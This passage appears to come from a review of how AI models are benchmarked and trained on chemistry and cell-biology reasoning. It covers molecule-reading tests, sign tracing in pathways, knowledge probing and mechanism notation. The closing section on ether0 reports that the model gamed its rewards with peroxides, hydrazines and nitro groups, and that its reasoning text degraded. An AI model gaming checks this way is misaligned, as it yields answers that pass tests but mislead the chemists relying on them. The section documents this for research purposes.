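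A step that disagrees with the reference may still be chemically valid. For example, ethyl acetate can be made from ethanol and either acetic acid or acetyl chloride, `CC(=O)Cl`. If a benchmark asks for the starting materials but records only one of these routes, a model that proposes the other is marked wrong, even though a chemist would accept its answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote the reference steps after being given the correct final answer, so each reference is one path to a known answer.

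Guo and colleagues accept much of this. They say the reference check measures agreement with the benchmark and does not prove that other reasoning is wrong, and they do not use it for the optimization tasks, which have many possible answers. They settled the templates before writing any references, so the answers could not influence which steps they chose. Three chemists also judged the steps in 300 solutions. The program agreed with the chemists' majority verdict on 87.4% of steps, while the chemists agreed with one another on 90.1%. Disagreements were most common in optimization, in ranking conditions and in working backwards from a product to its starting materials.

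The program is nearly as reliable as a second chemist on individual steps, but all-or-nothing marking magnifies the remaining disagreement. If the program and the chemists differ independently on 12.6% of steps, they will differ somewhere in 55% of six-step solutions, compared with 47% for two chemists. Some of these differences would help the model, since the program can also be too lenient. The researchers present the audit as a test of their reference method. A more direct test would have chemists review only the steps where a model and the reference disagreed, as the Yale-led physicists did with rejected answers.

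The template could also lower a model's accuracy by forcing it to work in an unfamiliar format. Guo and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without the template on the structure-reading and optimization tasks. The template raised success on single physical and chemical goals from 36.1% to 76.7%, and accuracy at deciding whether two strings represent the same molecule from 63.7% to 86.3%. Ring counting got slightly worse, with the average error growing from 1.34 to 1.46 rings. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered without extended reasoning, so the template may have helped by giving it room to work through intermediate steps, which reasoning models already have. It is therefore unclear whether templates lower the reasoning models' accuracy. The test also did not cover edits or reactions.

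### Counting atoms and pointing to them

Benchmarks can avoid disputes over reference solutions by asking only questions whose answers follow from the molecule itself. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, January 2026) contains 5,111 such questions about 849 molecules. RDKit computes every answer, so there are no published labels for a model to have memorised. The researchers acknowledge that chemistry software solves all of these questions trivially, but they argue that a model that can't identify the parts of a molecule has no basis for reasoning about how the molecule will behave.

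The benchmark pairs almost every question about how many of something a molecule contains with one that asks which atoms they are. For aspirin, a model might answer that the aromatic ring has six atoms because such rings usually do. To list them, it has to work through `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` and find that they are atoms 5 to 10. A third type of question asks for a molecule that meets a set of conditions, such as having a given number of rings.

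The benchmark also varies how each molecule is written. About half of the strings use a non-standard spelling. Aromatic rings are separately assigned at random to either lower case or alternating single and double bonds. With alternating bonds, aspirin becomes `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`. These changes don't alter the molecule, so a fall in accuracy would suggest that a model relies on familiar strings, much as the altered physics problems exposed a reliance on familiar formulas. Bartmann and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, ChemIQ, on which models did significantly worse at several tasks when the spelling was random.

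Some questions combine two, three or five tasks about the same molecule. Comparing these with single-task questions, after allowing for the usual compounding of errors, can show whether a model fails at a particular skill or at doing several things together.

Bartmann and colleagues tested 38 models and concluded that reading molecular structure remained a critical bottleneck. Training on chemistry did not guarantee this skill. TxGemma-27B, one of the three best chemistry-specialised models in the study, answered 5.0% of the questions correctly, with 7.0% on counting and 1.8% on identifying atoms. The strongest general models have since improved at reading molecular structure.

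### Building molecules and choosing between them

In November 2026 OpenAI published MedChemBench, a test of medicinal chemistry, the work of designing molecules that could become drugs. According to its announcement, *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, it tests how well models read molecular structures, interpret experiments and choose which compounds to test next. The 99 tasks draw on 117 papers and patents. Most place the model partway through a real research project and give it the biological target, the compounds so far and some of the results. The model has one attempt and no tools.

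*OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3%, GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 95.4% for reconstructing molecular structures, but 50.4% for ranking and choosing compounds and 47.0% for predicting numerical properties. The remaining part of the test covers explanations based on the evidence supplied. The two weak parts must carry less than a third of the credit for the total to be 84.5%, so the total mostly measures structure reconstruction and explanation.

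One task shows how quickly models have improved at building molecules. The model must join a central piece and two side groups while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten, producing a ring of only 15 atoms. GPT-5.6 Luna also failed all ten, producing two pieces with no bond between them. ChemCoTBench-V2 found these mistakes in earlier models, which could make a local change but lost track of the whole molecule. GPT-5.6 Sol made them even though it solved most of the corrected research-level physics problems, where it had tools.

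Another task concerns drugs that block PRMT5, a protein studied in cancer research. The model predicts how strongly three related compounds block the protein inside cells, how easily they cross cell barriers and how fast liver enzymes break them down. In the real project, compound 23 worked at a lower concentration, while compound 24 crossed the barriers more easily and lasted longer. Counting atoms and studying the drawings are not enough to predict that result. Like the ranking of reaction conditions, the task depends on experimental knowledge, and even an expert with the same information would get some predictions wrong. Scores for experienced medicinal chemists on the same tasks would show how much of the missing half a model could realistically gain.

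The scores also depend heavily on the version of the test. According to the software company Vellum, in September 2026 OpenAI reported 49.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 47.4% for the earlier Sol model on an internal benchmark with the same name. On the published version, GPT-6 Astra scores 83.3%, 25 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of scores are not comparable, so the difference between 49% and 83% does not show that the model improved.

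OpenAI cautions that models may have seen the published sources in training and that the results do not establish whether models can discover drugs. It also considers the test close to saturation and has proposed a version in which models can look up information, run calculations and revise their work. The best model still loses half the credit for choosing compounds, so the test is close to saturation only if the questions lack the evidence needed to earn much of the remaining credit.

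## Causal chains in cell biology

Cell biology has few rules as strict as the atom counts a program can use to check a proposed molecule. Its questions are usually about what happens to one part of a cell when something disturbs another, and the answer depends on every influence in between. Frontier models have outscored the best student on a biology olympiad exam paper, but on a 2026 benchmark of cause-and-effect questions about cells, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only about ten percentage points better than guessing.

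### How signs multiply along a pathway

A regulatory pathway is a chain of molecules in which each one either activates the next, raising its activity, or inhibits it, lowering its activity. Many pathways end at a gene and change its expression, the amount of RNA the cell copies from it.

Suppose a drug inhibits protein A, A inhibits protein B, and B activates gene C. The drug lowers A, B rises because less A is holding it back, and C rises with B. Writing +1 for activation and −1 for inhibition gives the same result by multiplication:

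(−1) × (−1) × (+1) = +1

A solver who thinks that A activates B gets a product of −1 and predicts that C will fall, so one wrong sign reverses the answer. If the solver also thinks that B inhibits C, the product is +1 again, and the answer is right even though two of the three signs are wrong.

Up-or-down questions therefore don't follow the pⁿ formula for compounding errors. If a solver gets each sign right with probability p, independently, the direction is right whenever the number of wrong signs is even. For n links, the probability of that is

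[1 + (2p − 1)ⁿ] / 2

If a solver gets each link right 90% of the time, then over six links it gets the direction of the overall effect right 63% of the time and every link right 53% of the time. About one in six of its correct directions comes from mistakes that cancel out. As chains get longer, its accuracy on direction falls towards 50%.

The effect also depends on the cell's starting state. If B inhibits C, the drug should lower C, but expression stays the same in a cell that already makes almost no C. Likewise, an upward signal cannot raise the expression of a gene already at its maximum. The solver still needs to know whether the signal is upward or downward, because an upward signal could switch a silent gene on.

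### Questions and reference paths in PertReason

*PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from experiments that disturbed cells and then measured gene expression in each cell. Some experiments used drugs, and others used CRISPR, a gene-targeting technique, mostly to reduce a chosen gene's expression. The data cover six laboratory cell lines and four kinds of immune cell. Each question names a cell type, a disturbance and a gene, and asks whether the gene's expression rises, falls or stays the same. The team took the correct answers from a statistical test on the measurements and left out borderline cases.

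About 171,000 of the questions also have reference paths from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as "MAPK1 activates ETS1". A program searched the graph for paths from the disturbed gene, or from the drug's targets, to the gene the question asks about, favouring links between genes that are active in that type of cell. It collected up to four paths per question, each with at most four links, so the study's reported average length of four to six links must be the total across all of a question's paths.

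The program then multiplied the signs along each route and discarded every route whose product disagreed with the experiment. If the gene's expression had not changed, the program kept only routes that sent a downward signal to a silent gene or an upward signal to a gene already near its maximum.

A model answering a question sees whether each gene on the pathway starts at a low, medium or high level. In the standard version it also sees the routes that the search found, including misleading ones. It must explain its reasoning, choose one of the three outcomes and list the links it used. Three measures compare that list with the reference:

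- Edge recall is the share of the reference links that the model lists.
- Path connectivity records whether the model's links form an unbroken chain from the disturbance to the gene.
- Functional similarity compares the biological roles of the intermediate genes in the two paths.

A model's reasoning counts as correct if the chain is unbroken and edge recall is at least 0.5. A model can meet this standard despite a sign error that reverses the answer. When Kim and colleagues reversed one important sign in each of 160 reference paths, edge recall fell by only 0.21 on average.

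### Right answers with wrong reasons

The table compares three systems. Qwen3-4B is a small open model, and PertReasonLM is the same model after Kim and colleagues trained it on the benchmark. *Contextualizing Biological Perturbation Experiments Through Language* (Wu, Littman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, SUMMER, which gives a language model summaries of database entries and the results of related experiments. Accuracy is the average over the three outcomes, so guessing scores 33%.

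| Model | Paths supplied | Accuracy | Edge recall | Right answer, wrong reason | Wrong answer, right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 34.3% | 13.5% | 26.9% | 3.2% |
| SUMMER | No | 37.8% | 9.7% | 34.0% | 0.7% |
| PertReasonLM | No | 69.5% | 39.2% | 42.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 36.4% | 84.0% | 2.6% | 52.6% |
| SUMMER | Yes | 39.7% | 81.8% | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| PertReasonLM | Yes | 70.4% | 97.9% | 0.8% | 27.7% |

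Right answers with wrong reasons are common only when the model has to recall the pathway itself, and in that case they make up roughly six in ten of PertReasonLM's right answers. Some of the reasons marked wrong may be valid, because a cell can have several routes between two genes and the reference includes only a few. When the prompt supplies the paths, a model can score well on edge recall by copying them.

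When given the paths, the untrained Qwen3-4B usually failed in the opposite way. Of its 18,864 wrong answers, 87% came with a reason that counted as correct. It had most of the links but did not work out what they implied.

A single wrong sign can reverse a prediction, as in one of the study's examples where the models were given no paths. The drug IN1451 inhibits the protein MAPK1, which activates HIF1A, which in turn raises the gene LZIC. The signs multiply to −1, which predicts a fall in LZIC. LZIC did fall in two kinds of immune cell, myeloid cells and T cells, but in natural killer cells it was already low and did not change. Qwen3-4B answered "up" for all three. For myeloid cells it traced the right route but treated HIF1A as a repressor of LZIC. PertReasonLM got all three right and attributed the lack of change in natural killer cells to the low starting level.

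Kim and colleagues also tested two frontier models on a sample of 1,991 questions. GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% with paths and 40.5% without them, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.7% with paths and 44.0% without them. Supplying the paths raised GPT-5.6 Sol's edge recall from 22.5% to 82.3% but did not improve its score.

It is unclear how much of this failure is due to the models. They had no search tools and no training on these experiments, and the study reports no scores for biologists. Known links between genes may also be a poor guide to what happens in a particular cell. Wu and colleagues found that only about 3% of the gene pairs in their own benchmark interact physically, and that knowing about an interaction hardly helps predict an effect. GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the corrected research-level physics problems, but those questions usually contain the information that determines the answer.

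### What training added

Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in four stages. They first trained it on about 820,000 questions with answers but no explanations, then on writing explanations based on the reference paths, and then on filling in the hidden signs of links. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with 80% of the reward based on the answer and 20% on recovering the reference links. Average accuracy rose from 36.4% before training to 61.3% after the first stage, 68.1% after the third and 70.4% after the last.

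To test the model on unfamiliar material, the team held out whole cell types, such as T cells for the drug experiments. It also grouped genes by function and held out whole groups. The table shows the final model's accuracy.

| Test questions | Drugs | Genes turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cells, familiar gene groups | 77.2% | 75.6% |
| Familiar cells, new gene groups | 66.8% | 76.3% |
| New cells, familiar gene groups | 72.1% | 74.5% |
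| New cells, new gene groups | 68.0% | 78.6% |

Accuracy fell by up to ten points for drugs and hardly at all for genes. The 78.6% figure is the least certain because it is based on 361 questions. Only 24 of them have the answer "unchanged", and each of those counts for 1.4 points.

Two other tests were harder. Accuracy was 60.9% on drug experiments in a liver cell line that the model had seen only in gene experiments. It was 53.7% on experiments that raised the activity of pairs of genes, slightly worse than the 55.4% the model scored after the first training stage alone. Raising a gene's activity instead of lowering it reverses the first sign in the chain, so a model that traces paths should reverse its prediction. This test came closest to measuring sign tracking directly, and training on mechanisms did not help. But it involved only five combinations of genes, and the number of genes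 and the source of the data changed along with the sign.

### Reference paths chosen to fit the outcome

The program kept a path only if it agreed with the experiment, so agreement is not evidence that the cell used that path. If the signs in the graph had nothing to do with the cell's response, a path would still match a rise or a fall half the time. With four independent paths, at least one would match 94% of the time. Real paths to the same gene share links, which lowers that figure, but a match remains weak evidence. Some links also have no sign and record only that one gene "regulates" another, so a path with such a link is consistent with either a rise or a fall. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the paths as proxies for the mechanism.

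A biology expert checked 160 of the paths against the literature and judged 58.1% supported, 38.8% uncertain and 3.1% unsupported. Support was more common for drugs (72.5%) than for gene experiments (43.8%), and only 26.9% of the paths had evidence from the same cell type or context. The expert found support for every required link in 26.2% of the paths. The true share may be higher, because only 100 paths got the full link-by-link check. The expert knew each experiment's outcome, which can make a path look more convincing.

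In a second check, programs used fixed rules to score how well the models' explanations were supported, on a scale from 0 to 1. PertReasonLM scored 0.87, GPT-5.4 scored 0.77 and Qwen3-4B scored 0.57. Explanations that the team deliberately corrupted scored 1.00 for coherence but 0.05 for support, so coherence alone is little evidence that an explanation is sound. Functional similarity was slightly lower for the better-supported explanations, which makes it a poor measure of faithful reasoning. GPT-5.4's high support score suggests that a model can cite real biology and still predict the wrong outcome.

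The filter may have made the test easier for a trained model. A path to an unchanged gene passes the filter only if the gene starts out silent or near its maximum, so no unchanged gene in the test starts at a medium level. Because the prompt gives the starting level, a model trained on the filtered questions could learn to rule out "unchanged" whenever that level is medium, without tracing a path. The LZIC examples fit this pattern. LZIC started at a medium level in the two cell types where it fell and at a low level in the third. Kim and colleagues showed that extra training on answers alone did not match the gain from training on mechanisms, but those extra questions had not passed through the filter, so they would not have taught the shortcut.

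Their results on unfiltered questions allow a partial check. Before reinforcement learning, PertReasonLM averaged 71% on the eight sets of test questions in the table above. On similar questions, it averaged 56% where the graph had paths but none fitted the outcome, and 63% where the search found no path. Qwen3-4B scored about 35% on both kinds. Much of the gain from training therefore holds outside the filtered questions. The drop could be because the shortcut was no longer available or, where paths were supplied, because they were misleading. Scoring the model separately on genes with low, medium and high starting levels would show how much it relies on the shortcut.

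### BioMaze and the length of the chain

*BioMaze* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, takes its answers from findings in more than 6,000 papers on biological pathways. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B wrote questions from these papers, and experts rejected about 60% of the questions, which left 5,100. Some need a yes or no and others a short written answer. An LLM judge marks the written answers, and it agreed with human markers 96% of the time.

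The main tests used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, both far behind the frontier models of 2026. Most scores on yes-or-no questions were between 50% and 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Models could score like this because they often lose a sign or because they don't know the pathway. A smaller comparison that went up to GPT-4 found that stronger models did better overall, but all of them did worse when something, such as a mutation or a drug, had altered the system.

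The researchers also measured how accuracy varied with the number of reasoning steps. To count the steps, they gave Llama 3.1 405B each question with its correct answer and pathway and asked it to explain the reasoning. Step-by-step answers were less accurate on questions with more steps. This is consistent with errors compounding, but the step counts come from a model's explanations, and questions that need long explanations may also concern less familiar biology.

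The team then classified 200 wrong answers with the help of a biology PhD student. When models worked without a database, the most common cause was faulty reasoning, which the team defined as finding the right pathway but misjudging what happens along it. The other main cause was omission, or leaving out an important step or branch.

One apparent reasoning error concerns EspF, a protein that some gut bacteria inject into human cells. EspF binds to a human protein called Abcf2 and sets off cell death, which involves enzymes called caspases. The model was asked what happens to caspase activation if the cell makes less Abcf2. It assumed that Abcf2 helps EspF and predicted less activation. Activation actually increases, because Abcf2 restrains one of the caspases. But the only information in the question about Abcf2 was that it binds EspF and that its function is unknown. Those facts aren't enough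 to work out whether Abcf2 promotes or restrains caspase activation, so the error looks more like missing knowledge than faulty reasoning.

In an example of omission, the model was asked whether the protein BAMBI helps or hinders cell division driven by the Wnt pathway. It recalled that BAMBI blocks several other signals and answered that BAMBI hinders division. It left out a second branch, in which BAMBI binds to parts of the Wnt pathway and strengthens the pathway's signal.

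BioMaze grades only the final answer, so two sign errors that cancel would go unnoticed. *BIOME-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark, makes the related criticism that BioMaze emphasises moving through a graph over writing out a chain that gives the state of each molecule.

Newer models may still overlook inhibition too often. *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models* (Tewari, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) compared whole signalling networks written by Gemini 3.0, GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 with networks that specialists had assembled from the literature. In the specialists' network for the enlargement of heart muscle cells, 13.6% of the links were inhibitory, compared with 9.5% in Gemini's version, 10.7% in GPT's and 8.3% in Claude's. These percentages don't show that any particular link has the wrong sign, but a model that overlooks an inhibitor will misjudge the causal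 chains that run through it.

### Letting a model search a pathway graph

Zhao, Ma and colleagues also built PathSeeker, a program that lets a language model search a graph of 15,131 links from KEGG, a standard collection of pathway maps. The model first searches by keyword and receives a connected piece of the graph. It can then pick one link and retrieve its neighbours, and it repeats these searches until it has enough information. In a final run, the model reads everything the searches found and writes the answer.

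The table shows the share of written answers that the judge accepted. The last column covers questions about a change to a system that another treatment or mutation had already altered.

| Model and method | Natural conditions | System already altered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 67.2% | 43.2% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step with two examples | 63.3% | 56.3% |
| GPT-3.5 with PathSeeker | 66.9% | 57.6% |
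| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step | 61.5% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step by step with two examples | 55.3% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with PathSeeker | 61.3% | 60.6% |

The graph made no difference under natural conditions. For altered systems, it raised Llama's score by more than nine points, but adding two worked examples to the prompt was enough to produce most of GPT-3.5's gain. PathSeeker's accuracy fell less than that of step-by-step answering as the number of reasoning steps rose. Faulty reasoning became much less common, and omissions became the main cause of error, often because the database lacked a link or the search missed it.

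A graph can also make answers worse. Think-on-Graph, an earlier method in which a model follows links outwards and prunes them, scored below plain step-by-step answering with Llama under both conditions. In *AdaPath* (2026), nine biomedical experts rated the reasoning behind answers to ten questions without knowing which method had produced it, and they also rated Think-on-Graph below step-by-step answering for both valid biology and relevance to the question. PertReason reports a similar result. Before reinforcement learning, its trained model scored 67.7% without paths, 66.6% with paths chosen without regard to cell type, and 68.1% with paths suited to the cell. Accuracy reached 79.2% only when the model received the reference paths, which already agree with the outcome.

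*DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that searches the literature as well as graphs. It uses GPT models to plan and to interpret evidence, and Gemini models to write the final answer. On BioMaze, the papers that the agent found were close in content to those behind the questions, with similarity scores above 70% in every subject area. BioMaze's questions come from published papers, so an agent that can search the literature may find the paper that reports the result. In a separate test of hypothesis checking, the agent's searches found 96.5% of the original studies. Finding the paper is a good way for a working biologist to answer such a question, but it does not help with an experiment that nobody has done yet, which is the situation that PertReason's held-out cells and genes simulate.

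## Training a model on one science

Training on cell experiments nearly doubled the accuracy of PertReason's small model. Researchers have also used domain fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on material from one field, to build models for chemistry and olympiad physics. Fine-tuning can add knowledge, make a model better at recalling knowledge it already has, or change how it works through a long solution, depending largely on the training method.

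### Texts, worked solutions and rewards

The simplest method, continued pretraining, trains the model to predict each next piece of text in the field's papers and textbooks, just as it was first trained on more general text. This mainly adds knowledge, because facts that recur in those texts become easier for the model to produce. It helps less with long solutions, because papers usually report a result without writing out every step that led to it.

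In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on questions with worked solutions and learns to predict each next piece of the solution. It learns both the facts in the solutions and the methods they use, such as listing the known quantities first or going back to check a sign. Often a stronger model writes the solutions, which researchers call distillation. Because the model learns to match the solutions, it also learns any mistakes in them.

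Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions, only a way to check answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. In a common version, the size and direction of the push for each attempt depend on

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one attempt in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43. The right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

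When reinforcement learning scores each attempt at a problem against the average of a group of attempts, the model learns nothing from the problem if every attempt earns the same reward. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one right answer in only 4% of groups of four, and in just over a quarter of groups of 32. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on things the model already does occasionally. It can make careful checking or correct recall more frequent, but it is a slow way to teach a fact that the model almost never guesses.

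### Facts borrowed from a stronger model

A wrong answer to a science question can come from a missing fact or from faulty reasoning with the right facts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, tried to measure how much each matters. They combined questions from ten science benchmarks into a suite called SciReas, keeping the types of question that need both knowledge and multi-step inference. They then built a test called KRUX, in which a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, answers a question and writes out its working. In a separate run, it extracts the general facts used in that working, which the researchers call knowledge ingredients. A weaker model then receives the question with those facts. If it does better, it had lacked the facts or failed to recall them. Its remaining errors suggest faulty reasoning.

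In their conference slides, Li and colleagues use a question about why an electric motor needs a variable voltage when the frequency of its supply varies. The voltage has to vary to avoid saturation, the point at which the motor's iron can hardly be magnetised any further. One relevant fact is that such motors need a constant ratio of voltage to frequency, but the solver still has to connect this to saturation. The magnetism in the iron grows with voltage divided by frequency, so lowering the frequency alone would push it too high.

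The weaker models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The team also trained versions of both on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions to about 462,000 competition mathematics problems and 512,000 science and engineering questions. The table shows scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Setup | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.3% | 28.1% |
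| Original model, with its own ingredients | 34.2% | 29.1% |
| Original model, with DeepSeek-R1's ingredients | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| Trained model | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Trained model, with DeepSeek-R1's ingredients | 54.5% | 54.7% |

The borrowed facts helped more than the training did. For both models, the gain from combining them is close to the sum of the separate gains, so the facts and the training probably fix different weaknesses.

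The ingredients may also contain hints about the answer, though. One GPQA question describes a treatment that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four structures plays no part in it. The answer is R-loops, hybrids of DNA and RNA. DeepSeek-R1's ingredients describe R-loops as not directly involved and another option as unrelated, so a solver who knew no biology could narrow the four options to two. The ingredients from Qwen's own working explicitly rule out R-loops.

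Li and colleagues checked 100 sets of ingredients by hand and found none that revealed an answer. As a second check, they gave each model its own ingredients and saw no significant change in its score. But that check cannot detect a leak, because a model given ingredients that repeat its own conclusions, right or wrong, will give the same answers as before. The researchers treat the gain from DeepSeek-R1's ingredients as an upper bound on what outside knowledge can add, and the R-loops question supports that reading.

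### Training on mathematics or on science

The team also trained models on only one of the two sets of solutions. On SciReas, Qwen rose from 37.1% to 42.0% after training on mathematics, 40.5% after science and 42.8% after both. On a harder subset, SciReas-Pro, it rose from 14.0% to 18.2% after mathematics, 16.1% after science and 21.1% after both. Training on mathematics seems to prepare models for science questions better than training on science does.

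Most of that advantage comes from the choice of questions. SciReas-Pro contains 1,260 questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong when allowed little reasoning and right when allowed more. Of these, 1,172 contain a number that suggests a calculation. On the other 88, the original Qwen got 11 right, the version trained on mathematics 12, the version trained on science 21, and the version trained on both 25. The corresponding Llama versions got 12, 12, 14 and 21. The samples are small, but on questions without calculation the gains came from the science solutions, especially in combination with mathematics.

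Training on mathematics did seem to improve recall. Li and colleagues found that the original Qwen scored 59.0% on MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice benchmark, with its own ingredients and 63.7% with those from its mathematics-trained version. Llama's score rose from 47.7% to 53.9%. When the researchers quizzed the original and trained models on the facts, both knew them about equally well. They conclude that training on long solutions helps a model bring up relevant facts it already has. But the trained versions also answered more questions correctly, so part of the gain could come from better conclusions included in the ingredients.

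Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters store much less knowledge than frontier models, so the share of errors caused by missing facts rather than faulty reasoning may differ at the frontier. Missing knowledge seems to matter there too, since the best models of late 2026 scored lower on the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond than on its reasoning half.

### Reaction mechanisms that keep every atom

Another way to reduce errors is to train a model to write in a notation that rules some of them out. A reaction mechanism is an account of how electrons move, step by step, as molecules turn into other molecules. Chemists draw it with curved arrows, most of which stand for a pair of electrons. Neukomm, Jončev and Schwaller (2025), in *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES*, turned these drawings into text. A MechSMILES string is a SMILES string with some atoms numbered,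 followed by a list of arrows. There are three kinds of arrow:

- An attack, (a, b), uses a spare pair of electrons on atom a to form a bond with atom b.
- An ionization, ((a, b), b), breaks a bond between a and b and leaves both electrons on b.
- A bond attack, ((a, b), c), moves the electrons of the bond between a and b to form a bond between b and c.

Borohydride, for example, is a common reagent that adds hydrogen to other molecules. Its first step with acetaldehyde is:

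`[BH3-:2][H:3].[CH:4](C)=[O:1]|((2,3),4);((4,1),1)`

The first arrow moves hydrogen 3, with two electrons, from boron 2 to carbon 4. The second breaks one of the two bonds between carbon 4 and oxygen 1 and leaves its electrons on the oxygen. The products are BH₃ and CH₃CH₂O⁻. The model writes only the starting molecules and the arrows, and a program works out the products. Arrows can only move electrons, so the atoms and the total charge always balance. The model therefore can't miscount the atoms in a product, an error that models often made on ChemCoTBench-V2.

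But many wrong mechanisms also balance. The arrows `((2,3),1);((1,4),4)` send the hydrogen to the oxygen and leave the electrons on the carbon. This conserves atoms and charge, but the negative charge ends up on carbon, which holds it much less readily than oxygen does, and the real reaction does not go this way. For one starting state in a similar reaction, Neukomm and colleagues report more than 1,000 permitted moves, only a small share of which make chemical sense. The model's choice among the permitted moves depends on what it learned from its training examples.

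The researchers trained a model of a standard design, T5, on two collections of known mechanisms, FlowER and mech-USPTO-31k. They set four tasks, each giving the model less information than the one before. The table gives the share of single steps and of whole mechanisms for which the model's first choice was correct.

| Information about the outcome | FlowER, steps | FlowER, whole | USPTO, steps | USPTO, whole |
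|---|---|---|---|---|
| The molecules after the next step | 99.7% | – | 96.6% | – |
| All final products | 84.3% | 96.0% | 96.5% | 75.2% |
| The main product only | 84.2% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 76.0% |
| The main product only, with no amounts for the starting materials | 83.3% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 73.3% |

The last task is close to what a chemist does in practice. On FlowER, the model got a higher percentage of whole mechanisms right than of single steps, which can happen when the failures fall in the longest mechanisms. For example, a model that gets nine three-step mechanisms fully right, and 18 of the 27 steps in a tenth, has 90% of the mechanisms right but only 83% of the steps. The step scores on USPTO are probably too high, because the team split that collection at random and similar reactions appear in both training and testing.

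The team also tested how quickly the model could learn new kinds of reaction. After 40 hand-annotated examples of each, it solved three of five test problems on ozonolysis, which splits molecules with ozone, up from none. It solved four of eight on Suzuki coupling, which joins two carbon fragments, up from one. These tests are too small to give a reliable success rate.

Neukomm and colleagues suggest using the model to check steps proposed by synthesis-planning software. In one planned route, it found a mechanism for every step except the last. They traced the failure to a badly formed chemical name in the original patent, which had probably led to a wrong structure. After they corrected the structure, the model found a simple mechanism. A missing mechanism is a useful warning but weak evidence of an error, because even with three candidates at each step, the model missed the known mechanism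 for about 13% of the USPTO reactions. The program also can't add a missing acid or catalyst, so it can fail to find a mechanism for a real reaction if the list of ingredients is incomplete. The notation doesn't cover reactions in which electrons move one at a time, and the team had no data for testing whether the model predicts the handedness of the products.

### ether0 and the shortcuts it found

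In June 2025 FutureHouse released ether0, a reasoning model for chemistry, described in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou et al., 2025). The team started from Mistral-Small, a general model with 24 billion parameters, and did no extra pretraining on chemistry texts. They trained it on 640,730 problems in 375 tasks. The answer to most is a molecule or a reaction, for instance a molecule with a given formula, a more soluble version of a given molecule, or the product of a reaction. The rest are multiple-choice questions about measured properties such as toxicity and smell.

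The team first trained the model on 14,021 shortened solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They kept solutions with wrong answers, because DeepSeek-R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems on many tasks and the aim was only to teach the model to reason before writing a molecule. They then trained seven copies of the model with reinforcement learning, each on a different group of tasks. Finally, they used solutions from those seven to train a single model, and trained that model with reinforcement learning on all the tasks.

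An answer earned 1 if it was correct and in the right format, and 0 otherwise, except that one of the seven copies could earn some partial credit. The check was exact for some tasks, such as turning a chemical name into a SMILES string. For solubility, another machine-learning model predicted how well the new molecule would dissolve. For synthesis routes, the ingredients had to be in suppliers' catalogues, and a reaction predictor had to predict that they would produce the target.

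Early versions of the reward had loopholes. When asked for a molecule with a given formula, the model learned to insert peroxides to reach the right number of oxygens, even though peroxides are often unstable. For C₃H₈O₂, for example, propyl hydroperoxide (`CCCOO`) has the right atoms, but propylene glycol (`CC(O)CO`) is a more sensible answer. The model also added hydrazines, groups with two linked nitrogens, to raise the predicted solubility. Hand-written rules and standard scores of drug quality did not prevent these behaviors.

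Narayanan and colleagues then rejected any molecule containing a ring or small cluster of atoms that was absent from a large collection of real molecules. That removed the implausible answers, but the model began to use too many nitro groups. These are common in real chemicals, but drug designers prefer to avoid them. The team filtered them out before the merging stage and, in the last 50 steps of training, gave a bonus to correct answers without them.

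The written reasoning also got worse during reinforcement learning. It began to include invented chemicals and stray text in other languages. After the team filtered out Arabic characters, Cyrillic ones appeared. The accuracy reward did not depend on how readable the reasoning was. Removing the bad reasoning before the final stage raised accuracy by a few percentage points.

On held-out problems that ask for a molecule or reaction, ether0 beat o1 and the other general models of the time, two chemistry-specialised models, and four human experts who worked without reference sources. It predicted reaction products with 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer, a dedicated reaction predictor, scored 64.1% on the same test after training on nearly 480,000 reactions from another dataset, and below 30% when the team retrained it from scratch on ether0's data. Part of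 ether0's advantage on this task must come from Mistral-Small's earlier training on general text.

The comparison with general models also favours ether0 because the team scored the test with the same checks it had used in training. A molecule that passed only because of a flaw in the solubility predictor would count as a success in both training and testing. On multiple-choice questions, where the answers come from experiments, ether0 scored 50.1% and o1 scored 52.2%. Adding one labelled example to each question put ether0 ahead.

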